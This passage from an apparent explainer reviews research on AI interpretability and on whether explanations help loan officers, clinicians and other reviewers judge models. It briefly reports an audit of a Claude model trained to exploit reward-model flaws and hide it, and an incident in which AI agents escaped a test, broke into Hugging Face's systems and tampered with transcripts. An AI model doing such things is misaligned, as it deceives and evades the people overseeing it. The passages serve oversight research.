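Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job rather than two. But other evidence points the same way. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in a Llama model activates in contexts that look unrelated, including mentions of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but it promotes the word "John" each time.

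Knowing what each neuron does is not enough to explain why the model refused a loan. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the most active neurons in one model and switched off the rest. When they kept 320 neurons per layer for each token, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Those neurons are a small share of the network, but a 300-token answer would still involve 96,000 neuron activations in every layer.

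Larger models may make this worse. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest. So far, the evidence mostly concerns what individual neurons do, while the applicant wants to know how thousands of them together processed her file. Cammarata may well be right that researchers will get much further than they expected.

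### Whether these explanations help an auditor

Even a partial account could be useful if it helped someone make a better decision. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose measuring an explanation's value as the difference between how well people score on a task with it and without it. They also calculate how well an ideal reasoner could do with the same information. An explanation computed entirely from the input and the prediction can't help an ideal reasoner who already has both, so it can only help people or machines that would otherwise miss something.

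In one test, a model audit, the researchers trained two language models on online comments, one with toxic comments included and one without. The auditor saw an input and one to five of the features that mattered most inside the model, then had to say whether the model had been trained on toxic comments. The language model Qwen3-14B stood in for a human auditor.

| Features shown | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
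|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

An ideal reasoner could have got almost all the available information from three features. So the simulated auditor had the evidence it needed but made little use of it. A trained person might do better, but the experiment doesn't show that.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. LIME heatmaps, which highlighted the words that influenced the model's output, raised their accuracy by 10 points, and showing them similar reviews as examples raised it by 8. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, so much of the heatmaps' benefit may not have come from what they revealed about the model. In the other experiment, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and the effects of the explanations ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1.

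Translations into text have done better in a different audit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an AI agent investigate a version of Claude that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. Agents that could read the translations found the root cause more often than agents that couldn't, even without access to the training data. Features didn't reliably help. Neurons may be useful too, since *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes experiments in which they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. But these audits looked for a fault in a model's general behaviour, which an auditor can find by examining many answers, while a reviewer has to explain a single decision.

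### Getting a finding to a claims examiner or a nurse

In the Claude study, Lindsey and colleagues described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache and high blood pressure, and had the model name one other symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances. The researchers traced this answer through features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The pregnancy contributed most to activating those features, followed by the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed them, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, a symptom of the gallbladder problems it had also represented.

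From an account like that, the nurse would learn which findings the model had relied on. But the researchers chose a textbook case, and they warn against taking it as a sign that anyone can trust a model's medical answers without an expert. In another case, about a man with swollen ankles, they couldn't tell whether the model was weighing the two likely diagnoses.

A nurse can receive such an account only if somebody has access to the model's internal activity. Hospitals and insurers that buy a commercial model usually get only text. Even expert investigators may get little more. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. The blogger Henry (2026) reports in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that the groups couldn't query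 the main model involved. They relied instead on the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, some of which the agents had tampered with.

An insurer that ran an open model could train its own translator. For Gemma-3-27B, a mid-sized open model, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The translator needs more compute for longer files, because it writes about 500 tokens for every token it explains. Explaining all of a 10,000-token text would take about 5 million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of texts longer than about that length. A claims file with years of medical records could easily be longer than 10,000 tokens, so someone would have to choose which parts to examine.

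The insurer would then need to measure how often the translations were wrong on real claims, and confirm the important translations by changing the model's internal activity and rerunning the case. Finally, someone would have to summarize the result for the examiner in a sentence or two and say honestly how certain it was. That summary could again leave out a cause.

Anthropic's production monitors are the closest example in deployment, but they are meant to detect misconduct by the model, and a model can refuse a claim for a bad reason without misconduct. No developer appears to give claims examiners or nurses readings of a model's internal activity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that opacity keeps AI out of many high-stakes financial and safety-critical uses, including some where the law requires explainable decisions. Where organisations use these models anyway,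 the examiner or nurse has to work with the answer and any reasons the model gives.

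## What non-expert reviewers understand from an explanation

How much an examiner or a nurse learns from a model's stated reasons depends partly on what they wanted to know. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by the computer scientist Tim Miller, surveys research by philosophers and psychologists on how people explain things to one another. Miller describes everyday explanations as contrastive, selective and social.

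Explanations are contrastive because a why-question compares what happened with something the person asking expected. *Explainable AI* (2017), a companion paper by Miller and colleagues, gives the general form as "Why P rather than Q?" People often leave Q unsaid. A loan applicant who asks why the bank refused her may mean "why me and not my neighbour?", and the bank employee has to work that out. A contrastive question is often easier to answer than a request for every cause, because the answer only has to cover the difference between the two cases. A SHAP chart is also contrastive, but it compares the applicant with the average applicant, which may not be the comparison the reviewer had in mind.

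Explanations are selective because people mention one or two causes out of many. They are also social because one person gives them to another, usually in a conversation, the term used in *XAI-P-T* (2020), a review that summarises Miller's work. The listener can ask about whatever the speaker left out. The explanation "Debt high relative to income" is selective, but the bank employee can't ask the software a follow-up question.

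### What fact-checkers ask for

Fact-checkers increasingly use AI tools, for example to judge whether a video is fake, and must then decide whether to believe the result. For *Show Me the Work* (2025), Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents about what an explanation should contain.

They wanted to see the specific evidence behind a verdict, such as the video frames in which the lips move wrongly. They also wanted the tool's steps explained in terms they already used. One journalist had looked up how a tool worked and found a 20-page academic paper about deep learning. She would have preferred to read that the tool had searched a year of someone's tweets and filtered them by certain keywords. Seven of the ten wanted to know who had built a tool or what data it was trained on. Some tools worked poorly with African accents,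 and knowing what was in the training data would help users judge when to be careful.

Many tools give a confidence score, but several of the fact-checkers didn't know how to read one. The director of a Polish organisation asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another fact-checker said that a bare score of 70% would make him more sceptical. He wanted to know the reason for the doubt, such as a key report whose author had often had papers retracted. Fact-checkers also value knowing what evidence is missing. Some publish verdicts of "unverifiable" because readers benefit from learning that a popular claim has no good data behind it.

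All ten fact-checkers said they give readers enough links and sources to repeat a fact-check, and Warren and colleagues conclude that AI tools should do the same. This kind of explanation would be a justification, because it would let a reviewer confirm that a verdict is right. Whether it would also be a causal explanation depends on where the account comes from. A log of the searches a tool ran records what the software did. But one fact-checker wanted tools to show their work "like we do as human beings", and the researchers point out that language models don't reason in a human-like, logical way, so such an account could easily be plausible but unfaithful.

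Software developers often decide what reviewers see, and they may not know what reviewers need. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues (2026) asked 194 students on a graduate software course to write explanations for a hypothetical device, operated by nurses or volunteers, that screens photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes. The students had some training in explanation methods and about eight hours for the task. Most used the technical tools competently but wrote explanations that, in the researchers' judgement, nurses and patients wouldn't understand. A written policy calling for clear, accessible explanations made little difference. When the policy was enforced, students complied with more of it, but their explanations hardly improved. The researchers had interviewed clinicians and patients beforehand, but they assessed the explanations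 themselves.

### Three ways to measure understanding

Researchers mostly use three measures of whether someone has understood an explanation. The easiest to use is self-report, in which people say how far they agree with a statement such as "I understand how the AI works". In forward simulation, people predict what the model will output on new cases. In the third measure, people state the rule they think the model follows.

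The same person can do well on one measure and badly on another. Suppose a bank employee has seen a sensible reason beside every refusal for a year. She may feel that she understands the model, although she has never tried to predict a score. Her colleague may notice that refusals cluster in certain districts and predict them well, but still say that the model relies on debt because the screen lists debt as the reason. People can also learn a pattern without being able to describe it, as native speakers do with grammar.

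Forward simulation is harder to bluff through than the other two tests, but passing it doesn't prove that someone knows what caused an output. An employee who thinks the model uses the bank branch, when it actually uses the postcode, may still predict most scores correctly.

### Explanations that are partly wrong

Baer and colleagues used all three measures in one experiment and controlled how correct the explanations were. They showed 200 people wavy lines that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each line contained either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B) at a random position, among random bumps of about the same size. A coloured heatmap marked the part that had decided the class, but didn't reveal whether to look for a peak or a valley. Participants had to work that out from 20 practice lines, guessing the class of each and then seeing the AI's answer. They then predicted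 its answers for 20 more lines without feedback.

The study used no AI. The researchers had generated the lines and the classes themselves, so they knew which part mattered. For one group, the heatmap covered that part fully. For the other groups, they shifted it sideways, so it covered 85%, 70% or 55% of the relevant part and some of the irrelevant line next to it.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average share of the AI's answers predicted | People who named the real rule |
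|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. People's predictions were clearly worse with the 70% and 55% correct heatmaps than with the 100% correct one, and about equally poor with both. The difference in results between the 100% and 85% heatmaps could have been chance.

With fully correct heatmaps, some people predicted the AI very well and others did little better than guessing, a difference the averages don't show. With the two least correct kinds, nobody got more than 75% right. Less correct explanations therefore mainly reduced the number of people who understood the AI well enough to predict it, but many people couldn't predict it even with a fully correct explanation. The format may have contributed, since 23 people across the four groups described only the coloured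 areas, and not the line underneath, when asked what the AI was looking for.

Among the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps, 23 predicted at least 80% of the answers. Guessing would produce a score that high only about 0.6% of the time, so luck can't explain their results. Yet only 12 of the 23 named the peaks and valleys. Nine described a different pattern and two said they found none. They may have learned to use the heatmap without working out the rule, or known the rule but struggled to put it into words. Some people also named the rule without predicting well. In the 85% group, only eight of the 17 people who named it predicted at least 80% of the answers. Some of the others may have mentioned only "peaks", which was enough to count as correct.

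Self-reports were the least informative measure. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked. With the 70% and 55% heatmaps, 40% and 37% still agreed, although these groups could barely predict the AI. In the fully correct group, people who rated the explanations higher also tended to predict somewhat better, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.43 depending on the question. In the other groups, most of the correlations were close to zero. A manager therefore learns little when reviewers say they understand the software, especially if nobody has checked how faithful its explanations are.

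The experiment was deliberately artificial. A loan officer already knows that debt matters, and this knowledge could make up for a poor explanation or make it more misleading. Real models also usually follow more complicated rules than "peak or valley". Because every participant saw a heatmap, the results can't show whether a mostly wrong explanation is worse than none.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

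People overestimated how well they understood things long before they used AI. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes an experiment that the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil reported in 2002. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote detailed explanations of how four of these things work, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the mechanisms. They overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or how to cook pasta. Rozenblit and Keil called this the "illusion of explanatory depth".

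People probably overestimate how well they understand a system partly because they confuse knowing how to use it with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works but wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio behaves. Similarly, a bank employee who knows what a score means and when to refer a case upwards knows how to use the lending software, but not necessarily how it works. People also tend to think they understand a system once they can name its parts, so an employee who can list the model's inputs may believe she knows how it combines them. Easy access to answers may strengthen this illusion, as *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people to some extent count what they could look up, or ask an AI, as something they already know.

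*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations of an AI model create the same illusion. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website. They saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests, each with a risk of default that a model had predicted from seven inputs. Red and blue shading showed the SHAP value of each input, and people could load more requests or invent their own to see what the model predicted. Afterwards they wrote down how the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict, and saw how many they had got right. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at different stages of the study. Forty people did this on a video call with a researcher and 107 did it alone online.

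| When people rated their understanding | Video call | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online group feel that they understood the model better, but by the end they rated their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanation. They had answered an average of 2.66 of the eight questions correctly, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. The people on video calls did only slightly better, averaging 2.85.

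Answering the questions barely lowered people's confidence until they saw the results. Writing an explanation clearly lowered their confidence only on the video calls, where they spent about 11 minutes on the task, compared with 7 minutes online. A reviewer who has to write down how a model behaves may therefore notice a gap in their understanding, but perhaps only if they take the task seriously.

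The study has some weaknesses as a test of the illusion. Almost anyone would lower their rating after learning they had got most of a test wrong, even if the test was unfair. The questions were also about the model's general behaviour, while each SHAP value explains a single prediction, so some people may have understood the individual loan requests better than their scores suggest. And because everyone had seen the explanations before the test, the results don't show whether the explanations helped people predict better.

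### Inferring more than an explanation supports

A reviewer can read every number in an explanation correctly and still draw a false conclusion from it. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants saw three explanations of the same applicant's score: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how the score would change if one input varied and the others stayed the same. For each explanation they answered four questions:

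- Which inputs had the biggest effect on the score?
- Did a particular input raise or lower it?
- Would the score go up or down if that input increased?
- What could the applicant change to reach a score of 50?

None of the explanations contained the answers to all four questions. Participants mostly read the information they had correctly, but they rarely noticed when an answer was missing. Instead, they assumed something about how the explanation worked and used that assumption to produce an answer.

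| Explanation | Unsupported conclusion | People who drew it |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP chart | An input's current effect shows which way the score would move if the input changed | 4 of 9 |
| Counterfactual | The inputs that need to change are the ones that mattered most to the current score | 7 of 9 |
| Curves | The steepest curve belongs to the most important input | 9 of 9 |
| Curves | The same trends apply to other applicants | 9 of 9 |

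The mistake about SHAP charts is easy to make in the loan case. Suppose a model gives its best scores to people with about four credit accounts. An applicant with one account and another with nine could both get the same negative bar labelled "number of accounts". A reviewer who takes the bar to mean the number is too low would give good advice to the first applicant but bad advice to the second.

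An explanation is simple because it leaves out details of how the software produced it. Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky" because readers need those details to tell whether conclusions that go beyond what the explanation shows are justified.

Giving participants more explanations didn't solve the problem. The three explanations together answered every question, but participants who saw them side by side often kept relying on a favourite and took the others as confirmation. A chatbot that responded to each question with a suitable explanation didn't reliably help either. One participant read the right chart for seeing which inputs mattered, but still insisted on using the curves for this because they also showed what would happen if the inputs changed. The chatbot had supplied the right information but hadn't pointed out that the participant's earlier reasoning was wrong.

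The researchers therefore built a chatbot that identifies what the user wants to know and checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer it. If it can't, the chatbot first explains why, then shows one that can. A language model handles the conversation using a prepared description of what each type of explanation can and can't support, and separate software calculates the explanations.

In an online study, 316 people each worked with either SHAP charts or curves. Some got only the explanation and a short note about it. Others could also talk to the full chatbot or to a version that pointed out the limits of an explanation but didn't offer another explanation. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. The right answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation".

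| Help available beforehand | Unanswerable questions recognised, SHAP charts | Unanswerable questions recognised, curves |
|---|---|---|
| Short note only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that points out limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also shows a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

People who used the full chatbot also did better on the questions that had an answer, up from 67.6% to 80.4% for SHAP charts, so they weren't just choosing "cannot tell" more often after hearing several times that an explanation couldn't answer their question. However, they took the test straight after the conversation and had spent about six minutes longer on the study than the people with only a note. Nobody knows whether the effect would last through months of work. Even with the full chatbot, people got more than a third of the unanswerable questions wrong.

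During the conversations, 77.5% of the questions people asked went beyond the explanation they were shown. Readers may usually want information that an explanation doesn't contain in ordinary use too, although the study required them to ask at least ten questions. The chatbot corrects only how people read the explanation, so if a SHAP chart misrepresents the model, even someone who reads it correctly will be misled.

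### Explanations written by AI

Another remedy is to have a language model explain a chart in words. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven visual explanations, including SHAP, LIME and image heatmaps. Each person saw every picture twice, once without text and once with a text by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about what the picture showed and how to read it. On a five-point scale, the text raised people's agreement that they understood how the model worked from 3.61 to 3.96, and their trust in its prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Reported understanding rose for all seven pictures, most for a heatmap of a faulty circuit board.

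The study didn't ask participants to make predictions or answer questions about the charts, so it didn't test whether they understood the models any better. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have helped people understand, or may have created an illusion of understanding by making the model's decision sound logical. Participants in Chromik and colleagues' online group also rated their understanding higher after seeing explanations, but lowered their ratings after a test.

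The texts also included information that did not come from the chart. The one about the circuit board mentioned an earlier study in which heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That is a good reason to trust a heatmap, but it doesn't explain why the model rejected this board. The language model worked from the picture and some background notes, so it could also misread the chart, which was itself an imperfect account of the model being explained. A fluent paragraph would make it harder for a reviewer to notice errors in either the chart or the language model's reading of it.

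Explanations can also start from what readers already believe. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked ten people how they spot fake product reviews. The interviewees looked for signs such as details of personal experience and a coherent story. The researchers then had a language model explain a fake-review detector's verdicts in these terms, and 166 people compared the results with highlighted words. The written explanations rated better on understandability, satisfaction, trust and persuasiveness. This is to be expected, since they were designed to match people's own reasoning and so would almost inevitably seem plausible. The ratings don't show whether the detector had responded to personal details or to something else.

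### How often researchers test explanations on people

Most research on explainable AI doesn't seem to involve the people who would read the explanations. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on the subject, of which only 253 had terms such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in their titles or abstracts. They read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, reported tests with people. A news article from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the researchers work, gives the number as 126.

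The true share of papers that tested their explanations on people is probably higher than 0.7%. Suh and colleagues counted a paper as untested if its title and abstract lacked their search terms, which didn't include "user study", a common name for such tests. Chromik and colleagues tested 147 people, for example, but nothing in their title or abstract matches the search. Suh and colleagues argue that even if they had missed nine tests out of ten, the share would be only 7%. But they also cite an earlier review of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which about one in five had evaluated explanations with users. Those papers are a more selective group, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the review suggests that 0.7% is a large underestimate for the best-known research. By either figure, most papers offer no evidence that anyone understood the explanations.

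Of the papers that mentioned people in this way, 109 did not test their method on anyone. Some claimed their method was explainable by design and needed no test. Others compared its output with labels that people had supplied earlier.

Tests on people can also be weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 didn't report how many people took part. Some tests relied on two or three experts, and many used students in place of doctors or pilots. In many, participants did little more than answer yes or no to whether the output was explainable, or choose between the new explanation and an obviously bad one. Few of these tests would show whether a reviewer could predict the model's next decision.

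## Whether explanations help reviewers catch mistakes

A reviewer who misunderstands a model may still notice when it gets a case wrong. The bank employee doesn't need to know how the model weighs debt to see that it scored an applicant on a salary with a digit missing. Software designers often add explanations hoping that reviewers will catch more errors like this.

Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, describe how explanations are supposed to help reviewers. If an explanation is illogical or conflicts with something the reviewer knows, the reviewer has a reason to reject the output. If it makes sense, the reviewer has a reason to keep an output they might otherwise have rejected. Researchers call accepting a wrong output "overreliance" and rejecting a right one "underreliance".

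### Accuracy, agreement and caught errors

Suppose the bank's model is right about 80 loan files out of 100 and wrong about the other 20. Two equally skilled teams review the same files, but only one team sees explanations. These counts are invented:

| Result | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, out of 80 | 70 | 74 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, out of 20 | 12 | 16 |
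| Agreement with the model | 82 | 90 |
| Correct final decisions | 78 | 78 |
| Model errors caught | 8 | 4 |

The team with explanations caught half as many errors as the team without them. The bank would miss this if it measured only agreement, which would make the explanations look like a success, or only accuracy, which was the same for both teams because reviewers with explanations accepted four more right outputs and four more wrong ones. Both teams did slightly worse than the model would have done alone.

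With a more accurate model, the total number of correct decisions would not show the problem. If the model were right about 90 files, and the teams accepted the same shares of right and wrong outputs as before, explanations would raise the number of correct decisions from about 83 to 85. The number of errors caught would still fall by half, from four to two.

Counting the errors that people accept can also mislead, because a reviewer who agrees with a wrong refusal may have followed the model or may have made the same mistake alone. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues describe a method, proposed by Schemmer and others, that separates these cases. People first answer without help, then see the model's answer and decide again. Researchers count how often people keep their right answer when the model is wrong, and how often they correct their wrong answer when the model is right.

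### Small gains in average accuracy

Most experiments report accuracy. Haag (2026) combined 33 experiments from 27 articles in the meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. People who received an AI's answer with an explanation were 0.52 standard deviations more accurate than people who worked without AI. Most of this gain came from the answer, since they were only 0.09 standard deviations more accurate than people who received the answer alone. If reviewers' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the two differences would be about 5 points and 1 point.

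Even 0.09 may be too high. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, which rises with flaws such as unclear random assignment or dropping participants from the analysis. Explanations added 0.28 in experiments at high risk of bias but only 0.05 in those at low risk, and the 0.05 could have been chance.

The type of explanation didn't clearly matter either. Feature attributions added 0.11 and similar examples added 0.07, while counterfactuals made people slightly less accurate (−0.02), but the differences between the three types could have been due to chance. When Haag removed five unusual results, the average gain hardly changed and most of the variation between experiments disappeared. So the finding that explanations add little accuracy is fairly solid, at least for tasks in which people choose from a fixed set of answers. But the meta-analysis didn't measure how many of the AI's errors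 people caught.

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, studied reliance as well as accuracy. They asked 320 people to predict either whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned above a certain amount. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o. Some also saw a paragraph of reasons in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

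None of the paragraphs meaningfully changed people's accuracy. But people followed the AI more often when it gave reasons, whether it was right or wrong, as in the invented table. They did so even though they learned after every case whether their decision had been correct. An analysis the researchers had not planned in advance suggested that the more persuasive paragraphs also slowed people down and made them worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

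### Screening submissions to MIT Solve

These participants were members of the public working on practice data. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied people assessing real submissions to MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. For the experiment, they recruited 72 experts connected with MIT Solve and 156 other screeners to decide which of 48 submissions to a 2024 health equity challenge deserved a closer look.

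GPT-4 recommended passing 20 submissions and rejecting 28. Some of the recommended rejections were based on factual criteria and others on matters of judgement. Screeners worked without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation alone, or with the recommendation and a written rationale.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI shown | Recommendation only | Recommendation and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |
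| Reject on factual grounds | 59% | about 80% | about 80% |
| Reject on a matter of judgement | 24% | 44% | 56% |

*Share of screeners' decisions that matched GPT-4's recommendation*

The recommendation alone had a large effect in every row. The rationale increased agreement only when GPT-4 rejected a submission on a matter of judgement, by about 12 percentage points. Experts were as susceptible as non-experts.

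To find out whether the extra rejections that came from following GPT-4 more often were right, Lane and colleagues compared the screeners' choices with outside judges' ratings of the submissions. Screeners who saw only the recommendation chose better submissions than both those who worked alone and those who also saw a rationale. The team's conference paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), however, reports that both groups with AI did better than people working alone. According to *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a news report on the latest version of the study, only recommendations without a rationale improved decisions. The versions disagree about whether screeners who saw a rationale did better than those without AI, but none finds that they did better than those who saw only the recommendation.

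According to Wright, the latest version also reports that the rationales led screeners to reject more submissions that an independent expert panel thought should advance, and that they reduced "productive overrides", in which a person correctly overrules the AI.

The experiment has limits. The panel's view of which projects are promising is a judgement, so a "mistake" is less clear-cut than a misread salary. The team planned for around 400 participants in its AEA RCT Registry entry, but only 228 took part. GPT-4 is also old by now. A newer model might make better recommendations, but it might also write more convincing reasons for its bad ones.

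### Wrong explanations and wrong diagnoses

An explanation can be wrong even when the AI's answer is right. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Imperfections of XAI* by asking 136 people with different levels of expertise to identify birds in photographs. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with either a written explanation or similar photographs, and answered again. Some explanations didn't match the species the AI had named.

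The researchers found that incorrect explanations affected both how much people relied on the AI and how well they did with its help. An experienced birdwatcher might notice that the explanation describes another species, but then has to decide whether the AI's answer is wrong too. A beginner might miss the error and learn something false about the bird. Reviewers in other fields also have to judge the answer separately, because an AI can give a correct answer with an incorrect explanation.

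Doctors have the expertise to notice bad explanations, but they can still be misled by bad answers. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The clinicians were right 73% of the time without AI. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with heatmaps of the chest X-rays.

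The researchers also tested deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The heatmaps for these models marked parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, which gave clinicians a visible warning. The models still lowered clinicians' accuracy by 9.1 points with heatmaps, compared with 11.3 points without them, and the difference could have been chance.

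In a newer experiment, *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster and colleagues had 220 physicians read chest X-rays with an AI's advice. One type of explanation marked the relevant area of the X-ray, and the other showed similar images from earlier patients. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with the marked area and 85.3% with the similar images. When the advice was wrong, they were right only 23.6% of the time with the marked area and 26.1% with the similar images. Marking the area therefore helped physicians more than similar images did when the advice was correct, but not when it was wrong. Because every physician saw an explanation, the experiment doesn't show how they would have done with the advice alone.

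### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Some researchers think these disappointing results come from testing explanations that are hard to use. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. If checking the explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, they may sensibly accept the answer without doing either.

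Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. When the mazes were hard and the explanations easy to check, people accepted fewer wrong answers with explanations than without them. When the mazes were easy, explanations made little difference, because people could check the answer almost as quickly without them. The article concludes that changing how much effort it takes to engage with explanations, and how much people gain from doing so, could reduce overreliance.

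*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps when the reader can use it to verify the answer. A line through a maze meets this test, since anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. A Lean certificate for a mathematical proof goes further, because a computer can check it. A bar chart of the inputs to a loan score fails the test, because a reader can accept every bar and still not know whether the applicant will repay.

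Grammar is another task where people can check an answer once somebody points out the problem. In one of two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 210 people corrected short texts with an AI's suggestions. Across both experiments, people overrelied on wrong suggestions less when they got full explanations than when they got none, so explanations can help people catch mistakes.

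The MIT Solve results mostly fit this account. A screener can compare a factual criticism with the submission, and the rationale didn't increase agreement with such criticisms. Screeners who saw a rationale and clicked around more were more likely to overrule GPT-4's factual rejections. When GPT-4 rejected a submission on a matter of judgement, screeners had much less to look up, and the rationale made them more likely to agree. However, unaided screeners agreed with only 24% of those rejections, so there was also much more room for agreement to rise.

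The account also explains why Marusich and colleagues' paragraphs didn't help. A table of facts about a student doesn't contain the final result, so a reader couldn't verify the prediction from any paragraph based on that table. In the clinical experiment, a heatmap on the wrong part of an X-ray showed that the model had a poor reason for its diagnosis, but a clinician still had to work out the right diagnosis from the rest of the case.

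A poor reason can even lead reviewers to reject good answers. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to overrule an AI when its explanations highlighted gender instead of factors relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. Evidence that a model uses gender is a good reason to investigate or replace it, but reviewers can't use that evidence to identify which answers are wrong. They would need a justification for each answer, and the explanation gives at best a cause.

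Results from contract review are harder to reconcile with Fok and Weld's argument. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues asked people whether a non-disclosure agreement supported a statement, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The answer was in the document, so an explanation that pointed to the right clause should have helped. But neither highlighted words nor influential training examples improved people's decisions beyond what they achieved with the model's answer and confidence score. This may be because a highlighted clause can show that a contract contradicts a statement, but confirming that a contract doesn't mention something requires reading all of it. An explanation may therefore make some answers much easier to check than others in the same task.

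This could also be why Haag found that no type of explanation was clearly best. Haag suggests that an explanation has to suit the task, so the same type may work well in one experiment and badly in another. For the loan reviewer, a note giving the salary the model used and the page it came from would make a missing digit easy to spot. But no explanation can let the reviewer verify a 14% chance of default, because the loan's outcome isn't known yet, and borrowers will often repay even when the estimate is good.

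### Reviewers who don't look

Reviewers may skip an explanation even when it takes little effort to check. Rand (2026), in *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. They could see why an AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another, which might have revealed that race or gender played a part, but they often chose not to look. They were most likely to skip the explanation when their bonuses depended on borrowers repaying.

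This made some sense for the officers. The bonus rewarded them for picking borrowers who would repay, and learning that the AI was unfair could have made them uncomfortable following profitable advice. A bank that wants its reviewers to look for bias may therefore have to reward them for it, because offering an explanation doesn't guarantee that anyone will read it.

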